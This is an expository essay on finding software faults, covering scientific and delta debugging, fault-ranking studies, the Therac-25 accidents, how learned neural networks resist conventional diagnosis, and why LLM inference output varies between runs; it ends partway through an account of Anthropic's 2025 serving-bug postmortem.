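# Finding faults by understanding software internals, and what changes when the software is learned

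## How engineers use a program's internals to find faults

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Programmers do this mostly by reading the code, watching it run and reasoning about how its parts fit together. The same knowledge helps anyone who has to argue that a program is safe to use. In certified software, engineers keep written links from each requirement to the code that meets it. Many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote, and much of this practice does not apply to them without changes.

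### Fault, error, failure

The word "bug" can refer to a failure, an error or a fault. Many engineers use the definitions of these terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver what it should. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may cause a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

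Suppose a programmer types "less than" where she meant "less than or equal to". The program now has a fault. The fault is dormant until the program processes the one value for which the difference matters, which may take years. A count in memory then comes out one too low, and that wrong count is the error. If the program prints it on an invoice, the customer sees a failure. If later code overwrites the count before anything uses it, the error causes no failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the output.

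Texts on debugging use different terms for the steps that lead to a failure. In *How Failures Come to Be*, the opening chapter of his textbook, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller writes that a defect causes an "infection" in the program's state, which then becomes visible as a failure. Course material from the University of Washington uses "fault" for the wrong state at run time, though the word can mean a line of code in other texts. The person debugging sees only the failure and has to work backwards through the thousands or millions of instructions that ran and the lines of code behind them.

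### Debugging as experiment

Zeller's method for finding faults borrows from the natural sciences. Lecture slides from Saarland University (2002), where he taught, list five steps: observe a failure, invent a hypothesis about its cause that fits the observations, use the hypothesis to make predictions, test them and adjust the hypothesis, and repeat until the actual cause is found. The slides define a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. An engineer can therefore test whether something caused a failure by removing it and checking whether the failure still occurs.

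In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller works through a small program that should print 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. He starts from the hypothesis that the program works, which predicts the output "11 14", and the run refutes it. Starting this way forces the programmer to write down what she expected. A later hypothesis is that the execution puts a zero into a[0], the first cell of an array. If so, a[0] should be zero when the program reaches line 37. The programmer halts the program there and finds a zero, so she next looks for what put it there. Saarland University adds two checks before anybody corrects anything, whether the suspicious thing is actually wrong and whether it causes this failure, because a programmer can easily find an ugly line that is unrelated to the failure.

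Experiments of this kind take little effort because, according to another set of Saarland University slides, programmers can control a run and repeat it at will, and they study the program itself rather than a simplified model of it. This advantage shrinks when a run depends on timing or chance.

### The main procedures

An engineer first collects the input, program version, settings and anything else the run depended on, and tries to reproduce the failure on demand. Until she can, a failure that seems fixed after a change may simply not have recurred yet.

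The input that reproduces a failure usually contains far more than is needed to cause it. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller describes a crash of the Mozilla web browser that followed 95 user actions and involved a page of 896 lines of HTML. His procedure, delta debugging, reduces such input automatically by splitting it in two and running the program on each half. If one half still triggers the failure, the procedure discards the other and repeats the process. If neither half does, it divides the input more finely and tries leaving out one piece at a time. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear. *Isolating Failure Causes* (Zeller, 2002) shows the first steps on the HTML page, where the browser still failed on 448 lines, then on 224, then on one block of 112 but not the other. After 139 automated test runs, the prototype had reduced the input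 to 3 user actions and a single line of HTML. That line contained the tag for a selection menu, which gives a browser programmer a good idea of where to look.

Delta debugging requires no knowledge of the program's internals. According to Saarland University, it requires only an automated test for the failure, and it works on code changes as well as inputs.

Engineers can find the change that introduced a fault by repeatedly halving the version history. Suppose last month's version passes a test, today's version fails it, and there are 1,000 changes in between. The engineer tests the middle version, keeps the half in which the behaviour changed, and repeats. This finds the responsible change after about ten tests, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. The version-control system Git has a command for this, "bisect". The search assumes that once the failure appeared, it remained in every later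 version. It doesn't explain why the change caused the failure, but the change is often only a few lines long and is recorded with its author's name.

Engineers need the code to follow dependencies backwards. Mark Weiser proposed a technique for this, program slicing, around 1980, and *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) summarises it. The engineer picks a variable and a statement where its value is wrong, and the slice is every statement that may affect that value at that point. If the tax amount on an invoice is wrong, the slice includes the line that multiplies the net sum by the tax rate, the lines that compute the net sum, and the conditions that decide whether those lines run. The engineer can ignore the code that lays out the postal address, which is outside the slice. But in most realistic programs the slice is too large to help.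 Dynamic slicing, a refinement by Korel and Laski, keeps only the statements that may have affected the value in one particular run, but even that set often stays large. Programmers rarely use such tools in practice.

Ranking by test results takes another route. Code that mostly failing runs execute is more likely to contain the fault than code that mostly passing runs execute; *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* gives this as the intuition behind the whole family of methods. The Ochiai score, one common way to put a number on it, is

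score = e_f / sqrt((e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p))

where e_f is the number of failing tests that run the statement, n_f the number of failing tests that do not run it, and e_p the number of passing tests that run it. The first bracket therefore equals the total number of failing tests, and the second the number of tests that run the statement. The score reaches 1 only if every failing test runs the statement and no passing test does.

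If two of five tests fail, a statement run by both failing tests and one passing test scores 2 / sqrt(2 × 3), or 0.82. A statement run by all five scores 2 / sqrt(2 × 5), or 0.63, and one run by a single failing test and no other test scores 1 / sqrt(2 × 1), or 0.71. The score measures only how strongly running a statement is associated with failure. Two statements that always run together therefore get the same score, even if only one is wrong, and a faulty statement ranks lower when many passing tests also run it.

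### How much the tools help

In a Saarland University comparison using 37 real and 37 artificial faults in open-source C programs, a programmer who followed dynamic slices would examine an average of 14% of the code (42 lines) before reaching the fault, compared with 30% (157 lines) using statistical ranking. Checking the five top-ranked places first and then switching to slices would reduce the figure to 11%. But these estimates are based on the assumption that the programmer inspects lines in the prescribed order and recognises the faulty one on sight.

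Parnin and Orso observed 24 graduate students looking for two faults, one in a Tetris game of 2,403 lines and one in NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads XML files. The students had 30 minutes for each task, with a ranked list of statements for one and ordinary debugging tools for the other. The ranking came from Tarantula, an older formula of the same type as Ochiai's. Over the whole group, the list made no significant difference on either program. Among the ten strongest students, it made a significant difference on Tetris, where those with the list took 8 minutes 51 seconds on average and those without it took 14 minutes 28 seconds. It gave them no such advantage on NanoXML, the harder task. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the NanoXML fault from 83rd place on the list to 16th for half of them and found no improvement.

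Ten students clicked on the faulty statement in the tool's list. One stopped there, but the other nine kept using the tool for another ten minutes on average, because they could not tell from the line alone what was wrong with it. The list did have an unexpected benefit. Quite a few students without it patched the Tetris rotation code so that the symptom vanished but the fault remained, while nobody who used the list to fix the fault proposed that kind of repair.

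In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues objected that the earlier study was weak evidence because it tested students on two small programs. They set 36 professional developers to work on 16 real faults from four Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Developers with an accurate list of suspect statements took 11 minutes on average to find and fix a fault, those with a mediocre list took 16, and those with no list took 26. The researchers constructed these lists rather than taking them from an actual tool, placing the faulty statements in the top five positions for the accurate list and in positions six to ten for the mediocre one. The study therefore shows how much a good list helps, but not how often a tool can produce one. The two studies' results are more compatible than their titles suggest. In the earlier study, strong students benefited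 in the Tetris task, where the fault ranked seventh, whereas in NanoXML the fault never ranked above 16th.

The best result in Parnin and Orso's survey of earlier work came from Whyline, a tool that answers questions about a program's output. A user clicks on part of the program's display, asks a question such as why a rectangle is blue, and sees the statements responsible. The user can then ask about those statements. In a trial with 20 people and two real faults in a program of 150,000 lines, those using Whyline finished twice as fast as those using an ordinary debugger. This is what we would expect if the slow part of debugging is understanding the fault, not just locating it.

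### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The machine could treat with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable had to move the right hardware into the beam for each. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together what happened from lawsuits and government files.

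In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed an underdose, but the patient had received a huge overdose, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the message. One of them reportedly explained that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into service, and four days later the same thing happened to a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat her keystrokes until the message appeared. It appeared only when the editing was fast, and an AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly.

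Hager had found the condition by experiment, and its cause was in the code. Once the operator had entered the type of treatment, the program set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds, and was supposed to check for edits while it waited. It checked only while a certain flag was set. The waiting routine ran several times in a row but cleared the flag at the end of its first run, so the program missed any edit after that. If the operator finished editing within the 8 seconds, the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays, while another task, running at the same time, turned the turntable to the position for electrons. Apparently the software did not compare the beam settings with the turntable position.

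A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, and investigators there could not reproduce the failure. During set-up the program ran one routine several hundred times, and each pass added one to a counter. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if that counter was not zero. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero, so the program skipped the check, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the wrong position. The doctors had prescribed 86 rads, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL spent a week on the hardware before it examined the software and found the flaw. Leveson and Turner report that the repair was to set the counter to a fixed nonzero value on each pass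 instead of adding one.

That failure looks random to a tester who can't see the code. Pressing the button at random moments would trigger it about once in 256 attempts, and the tester would have no reason to connect it to the number 256. Anyone who reads the line of code and knows the size of the variable can see when the check will fail and what to change.

A plausible explanation can do harm if nobody has checked it against the program's internals. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a microswitch, changed it, and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. An official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later thought that the software counter had probably caused the Hamilton accident too.

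The older Therac-20 also contained the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on the machine, and the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the same software mistake. Independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error occurred repeatedly without affecting a patient. For this reason, Leveson and Turner warn against overemphasizing individual bugs. They argue that the basic mistakes were poor engineering practice and a design that relied on software for safety, and that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious error. Engineers could find the Therac-25's faults by knowing its code, but they had to consider the whole machine to understand why those faults could kill.

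### Where the understanding lives

One person wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, with very little documentation, and left AECL in 1986. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had already described the danger of losing the people who understand a program. He argued that programmers should primarily aim to build a theory of how the program's execution solves the problem at hand, and that producing the program text is secondary. In his view, a program is alive as long as a team that has its theory stays in charge of it, and dies when that team breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results. Its death becomes visible when someone asks for a modification and nobody can give an intelligent answer. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

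Parnin and Orso saw students look at the faulty line without knowing what was wrong with it. *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers* holds that engineers often need a mental model of the system to trace a failure to its defect efficiently.

Large conventional systems are only partly understood. No single person knows all of a program with millions of lines, and the people who wrote its oldest parts have often left. Even small programs can be too hard to analyse fully. The Therac-25 software ran on a computer with 32K of memory, and in February 1987 an FDA director wrote that his centre could not possibly find all the software's potential failure modes. Whether people understand a system therefore does not separate conventional software from learned components.

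AECL found the counter in January 1987, even though the programmer had left, because the code was still there and each line did one definite thing that a stranger could work out. Engineers can work with a partial theory of a program because they can extend it when they trace a failure to a particular part of the code.

### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is also a program, in a narrow sense. People write code that multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed pattern, and the output for a given input depends on those numbers. Training sets some of them, called weights, which then stay fixed when the network is used. A large language model, the type of network behind chat assistants, has billions of weights. The network computes the other numbers, called activations, anew for each input.

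The computation passes through layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. With incoming activations of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −2, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the unit passes on zero. With activations of 3 and 0, it passes on 1.5. A person can follow one such step by hand, but a large model performs billions of them for every word it produces.

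Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the first layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Further layers transform these lists, and the attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary code picks one, often at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

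Training begins with random weights. In pretraining, the network processes a very large amount of text, and at each position the training program checks the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It then moves all the weights slightly in those directions and continues with the next batch of text.

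Fine-tuning continues training in the same way on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own outputs, and a person, a program or another network gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. Engineers don't write the weights themselves, but they choose the data, the reward and the training code, and any of these can introduce a fault.

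## What is lost when behaviour is learned, and what is not

Engineers who diagnose an ordinary program rely on four links: from a requirement to the component that meets it, from a component to its behaviour, from a change to its effects, and from a failure to its cause. Training damages all four to different degrees, but it leaves engineers some advantages that few conventional systems offer.

### From requirement to component

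Suppose hospital software must never suggest more than the maximum dose of a drug. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes a comparison that blocks any higher dose. The team can record where that comparison is in the code, as the rules for aircraft software require, and test it separately. If the maximum changes, they know which line to edit.

Now suppose a language model suggests the dose. Its developers can add several thousand correct prescriptions to the fine-tuning data, give a low reward to excessive doses, or state the maximum in the instructions that accompany each question. None of these lets them point to a part of the network as the dose check. A training step typically makes small changes to a large share of the weights, which also contribute to the model's grammar and arithmetic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks,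 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Developers can still link the requirement to training examples and tests, but the link is weaker because the usual test measures an average. Developers set some examples aside before training and score the finished model on them. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a good score on these held-out examples supports a promise about average performance on future data of the same kind. It doesn't support a promise about one requirement, because a model could get 99.9% of the held-out doses right and still suggest ten times the maximum for a drug that rarely appeared in the data.

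Engineers can recover the link for doses by having ordinary code check the model's answer before anyone sees it. But nobody knows how to write a comparable check for a requirement like "don't mislead the patient".

### From component to behaviour

Someone who had not written the Therac-25 program could work out that one variable decided whether the software checked the turntable. A weight in a neural network has an equally definite effect, multiplying an activation by a fixed number, but the result rarely stands for anything as specific as "check the turntable".

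Diagnosis would be much easier if each neuron (a unit in a layer) responded to only one property of the input. Some do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in an image classifier that detect curves, but reports that neurons responding to a single property seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the illustration of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An engineer who saw this neuron respond just before a wrong answer couldn't tell which of the four mattered, and switching it off might disturb the model's handling of all four.

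One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents one property of the input. A layer with two activations has two dimensions, so we can plot its state as a point on a flat sheet, with one activation on each axis. If two features have directions at right angles to each other, a third feature's direction cannot be at right angles to both.

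Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three features in two dimensions. Let the features be "the text is French", "it mentions a dog" and "it contains a date", and place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- date: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. An undated English text about a dog has only the "dog" feature, so the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The reading for "dog" is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The readings for "French" and "date" are both −0.5, which the next layer replaces with zero, so it recovers only "dog".

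| Text | First activation | Second activation | Reading for French | Reading for dog | Reading for date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Date only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three features change the first activation and two of them change the second, so neither activation has a single meaning, although each direction does. The scheme also makes mistakes when features occur together. If two are present, the next layer reads both at half strength. If all three are present, the activations are the same as for a text with none, so no method of reading them could tell the two cases apart. If each feature occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more coincide in about three texts out of 10,000,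 and all three in one out of a million. A failure with this cause would look random from outside, as the Therac-25's failures did.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to pass five artificial features, some more important than others, through two activations. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

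The Elhage team thought it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. Shi and colleagues add that a neuron with mixed responses doesn't prove superposition. If a network stores two features at right angles and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. With or without superposition, the engineer has to look at directions instead of single neurons. We know the directions in the toy example because we chose them, but researchers have to estimate them in a trained network, for instance with sparse autoencoders.

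### From change to effect

An engineer who wants to change how a program computes tax can list the code that uses the result and ignore the rest. Good programmers keep that list, called a program slice, short by dividing a program into modules that exchange only a few values. In an ordinary neural network, nearly every weight can affect nearly every output, so a slice would contain almost the whole network.

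The inputs also become entangled. Imagine a model that estimates the temperature of a room from two sensors:

estimate = w_A × (reading of sensor A) + w_B × (reading of sensor B)

During training both sensors always show the correct temperature, so any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect estimates. Because the readings are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at 0, they both end at 0.5.

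Now sensor B breaks and reads 0 in every room. In a room at 20 degrees, the model's estimate drops to 10. If the engineers retrain the model from zero with the broken sensor attached, the weights become 1 and 0. Sensor A's weight has doubled, although nobody touched sensor A or the code that reads it, so any later fault in sensor A will have twice the effect. Since the mid-2010s, engineers have summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". This applies to training settings as well as inputs. Similarly, retraining a whole large language model to fix one problem tends to damage abilities that were working, according to *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a research laboratory's overview of its work.

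The two-sensor example also shows why models with equal test scores can behave differently in use. Suppose another training run starts with weights of 0.4 and −0.4. Training raises each by 0.5, so that they add up to 1, and the run ends with 0.9 and 0.1. As long as both sensors work, the two models give identical, perfect estimates, so no test on such data can distinguish them. But if sensor B fails in a room at 20 degrees, the old model reports 10 and the new one 18. An engineer could have foreseen this difference by reading the two weights, but she can't do that with billions of weights whose meaning she doesn't know.

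D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They looked for this in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They repeated the training, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random steps, and got models with about the same held-out scores. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the held-out score doesn't cover. Some compare performance across groups, such as people with different skin types. Some use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as noisy images. Others change something in the input that shouldn't affect the output and check whether the output changes. In every application, they found signs that models with similar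 held-out scores behaved differently on these tests.

A flaw in the data shows up differently. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink did predict the diagnosis in that data, so we would expect every model trained on it to rely on ink too. An engineer who can train several copies can therefore compare their failures. A failure shared by all the copies suggests a problem with the data or the task, while one that appears in only some of them suggests that the training did not determine the behaviour.

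A later paper, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), supports the warning about test scores. Its method deliberately produces sets of models that score alike on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose between them, and that even a good score on unfamiliar data may be an accident. Both papers are older than today's large chat models, but their reasoning about what a test score can establish doesn't depend on the size of the model.

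A programmer expects the same source code to behave the same way each time she compiles it, so she can attribute any new behaviour to her latest edit. An engineer who retrains a model gets a new model, and even if its test score is unchanged, behaviour she didn't test may have changed.

### From failure to cause

Faults in conventional software can be harder to locate than the laboratory's overview suggests. It states that a conventional program fails at a line you can point to, whereas a network has no such line. The Therac-25's message "Malfunction 54" did not point to a line, but the search for its cause ended at a few instructions that a reader could compare with what they should have done.

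An engineer can also trace a network's wrong answer back through the activations to the weights, but she won't find a weight that is wrong in the way a mistyped "less than" is wrong. Training may have lowered the loss exactly as designed. The fault may be a batch of mislabelled examples, a reward that favoured confident answers, a bug in the code that prepared the data, or too few examples of some kind. All of these leave slightly different numbers throughout the network.

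The records are less useful too. Version control shows who changed a line of code, when, and often why. The final value of a weight is a sum:

final weight = starting weight + adjustment 1 + adjustment 2 + … + adjustment T

T, the number of training steps, is very large for a big model, and each adjustment comes from a batch of many examples. Even if the developers stored every adjustment, the sum wouldn't isolate the effect of one example. Each adjustment also depended on the values that earlier ones had given all the other weights.

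Engineers often can't find the cause even when training goes visibly wrong. The overview lists several possible reasons for a loss that doesn't fall or accuracy that stalls. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, may be badly chosen, or a layer may have stopped passing on any signal. The data may be on the wrong scale, or the loss may not suit the task. The laboratory's tool DeepLocalize records the values that pass between layers during training and uses their history to identify the layer or setting responsible. Such tools restore part of the link between a fault and its cause, but they depend on symptoms that appear during training, and a model that learned something nobody wanted may have trained smoothly without showing any.

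### What engineers can still observe and change

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks are hard to understand mainly because they are complex, not because they are opaque. In their view, no part of the learning process is hidden. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient (the list of slopes that training uses to adjust the weights), and they can repeat and vary experiments unusually easily.

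They have a good case, and it is stronger when we compare networks with conventional systems in real use. Investigators couldn't reproduce the Therac-25's failure at Yakima. By contrast, someone who has saved a model's weights, its complete input and the random choices made during a run can repeat the computation on a copy as often as she likes, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. She can then test for a cause as in conventional debugging, by setting any activation to zero, or replacing it with one from another run, and seeing whether the answer changes.

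Few running systems let an engineer overwrite one internal value to see what happens. A bank's payment system, for example, depends on live databases, clocks and other companies' computers, and nobody can copy all of that for a test. Overwriting a value may also crash an ordinary program. A neural network still produces an output after such a change, so a researcher can automatically measure the effects of thousands of them.

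These advantages apply more to a single run of the network than to its training. The most direct way to test whether a set of documents caused a behaviour is to train the model again without them, which for a large model may cost about as much as the original training. The advantages also shrink when a model browses the web or operates other software, because copying the model doesn't copy the websites and software it uses.

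Engineers can record the internal state of a language model, but they usually don't know what it means. When Zeller's programmer halted her program and found a zero in an array cell, the zero helped her because she knew what the cell was for and her hypothesis had predicted the value. An engineer can just as easily halt a language model after its twentieth layer and read the activations, often thousands of numbers for each token. But she rarely knows what those numbers should be, so she can't recognise an error in them.

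A successful theory of deep learning might not supply that knowledge. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to describe mainly how training proceeds and broad statistics of its results, such as how performance changes with model size. They compare their theory to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of the particular mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. Someone who wants to know why a model suggested the wrong dose to one patient needs mechanistic interpretability. The Barez survey describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

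Separately trained networks can develop similar representations, which Simon and colleagues cite as part of their evidence that a theory is possible. If these similarities are widespread, engineers could reuse some of what they learn about one network when they examine the next, despite underspecification.

Outside users of closed models don't even have access to the models' internals. A hospital that reaches a model only through its maker's online service typically just sends and receives text. It can't record or alter activations, and it may be unable to rerun an old case once the maker has replaced the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone carry out the experiments described above, but many of them keep the training data private. Outsiders can study how these models produce a failure but have little chance of tracing the failure to the data.

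### When a model writes the code

Engineers can also lose their understanding of ordinary software when language models write it. The code remains readable, and slicing, bisecting and halting the program work as before. But what Naur called the "theory" of a program exists in people's heads, and fewer people may build that theory for code they didn't write.

Two Anthropic researchers tested this in a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. All then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on average and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Programmers who used the assistant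 to get explanations or ask about concepts scored much better than those who relied on it to write or debug the code, but these subgroups were tiny and self-selected. The trial covered one library and about an hour of work, so it can't show how skills develop over years.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about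 39% to 21%. Developers didn't reverse changes more often, but He and colleagues note that the reversal rate misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code is to maintain. The company didn't assign AI use at random, and its generous AI budget makes it an unusually favourable case.

Reviewers also increasingly use AI to understand the code they review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review.

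## Reproduce the failure and decide whether the code or the model is at fault

When someone reports a bad answer from a language model, an engineer first tries to reproduce it, as she would with any program. But the model may answer the same question badly once and well the next time, so she needs to know how often it fails before she can tell whether a change has helped. She also has to decide where to look, because the fault may be in the code that runs the model, in the code that trained it, or in what the model learned.

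### Why the same input can give different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the code usually picks each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the likelier tokens. At temperature 0 the code always picks the most probable token, so the answer should never vary, but in practice it often does.

The reason is rounding. Computers store each number with limited digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at every step and ends with 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, then rounds the total of 100.8 to 101.

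Neural networks consist largely of such sums, and the software on a graphics processor (GPU) chooses the order that makes best use of the chip. That order can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processing units. If the batch holds one request, the GPU splits that request's sum between the units, which amounts to adding in pairs. If it holds four, each unit takes whole requests and adds from left to right. The rounding in one user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests are in the batch.

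In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because the other requests sent to the server vary. Many engineers had blamed processing units that finish in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time. A whole server would also repeat its results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the others send.

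An AI lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while 8 said "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference that changes which one is picked can change the rest of the answer.

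The lab then replaced the GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one per set.

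This remedy makes the model slower. In the lab's test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of its new routines. Zhao and colleagues found that such routines cut the amount of text a server can produce by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed its whole batch by 56%, which may be why engineers mostly keep deterministic runs for debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids much of the slowdown by keeping the fast routines and controlling the batches instead. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant routines in the same time, but it guarantees repeatable output only while the hardware and software versions stay the same.

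An engineer diagnosing one failure can usually accept a slow server. The greater risk is that the failure will not appear in a repeatable run. A server that always uses one batch size may never show a fault that appears only at certain sizes, and temperature 0 will prevent a failure that begins with an unlikely token. The engineer should therefore reproduce the failure under the original conditions first, then remove the sources of variation one at a time.

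### How many runs it takes

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that probability has to be 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a failure rate of 0.8%, n is −2.996 / −0.00803, or about 373 runs. At 16%, 18 runs are enough, while at 0.1% the engineer needs 2,995. For small p, n is roughly 3/p, so testing alone becomes impractical for very rare failures.

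The same number applies after a repair. If the failure rate is 0.8% and an engineer's change has no effect on it, she will still see 373 good answers in a row about one time in twenty.

The formula holds only when runs are independent. If 0.8% of conversations go to a faulty server, and every message in a conversation goes to the same server, an engineer who sends 373 messages in one conversation has only a 0.8% chance of reaching the faulty server. She needs 373 separate conversations. Similarly, 373 runs at temperature 0 on an otherwise idle machine may repeat the same computation 373 times.

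The rate also has to include only failures she can notice. If only half of the faulty server's answers are noticeably bad, p is 0.4% and she needs 748 conversations.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. At first the company could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three faults, all in the software that ran the models.

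The first, a routing error, appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs (up to a million tokens), which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers sent many more short requests to these long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used the programming assistant Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

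On 25 August, engineers introduced a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some programmers received code with obvious syntax errors. Engineers undid the change on 2 September.

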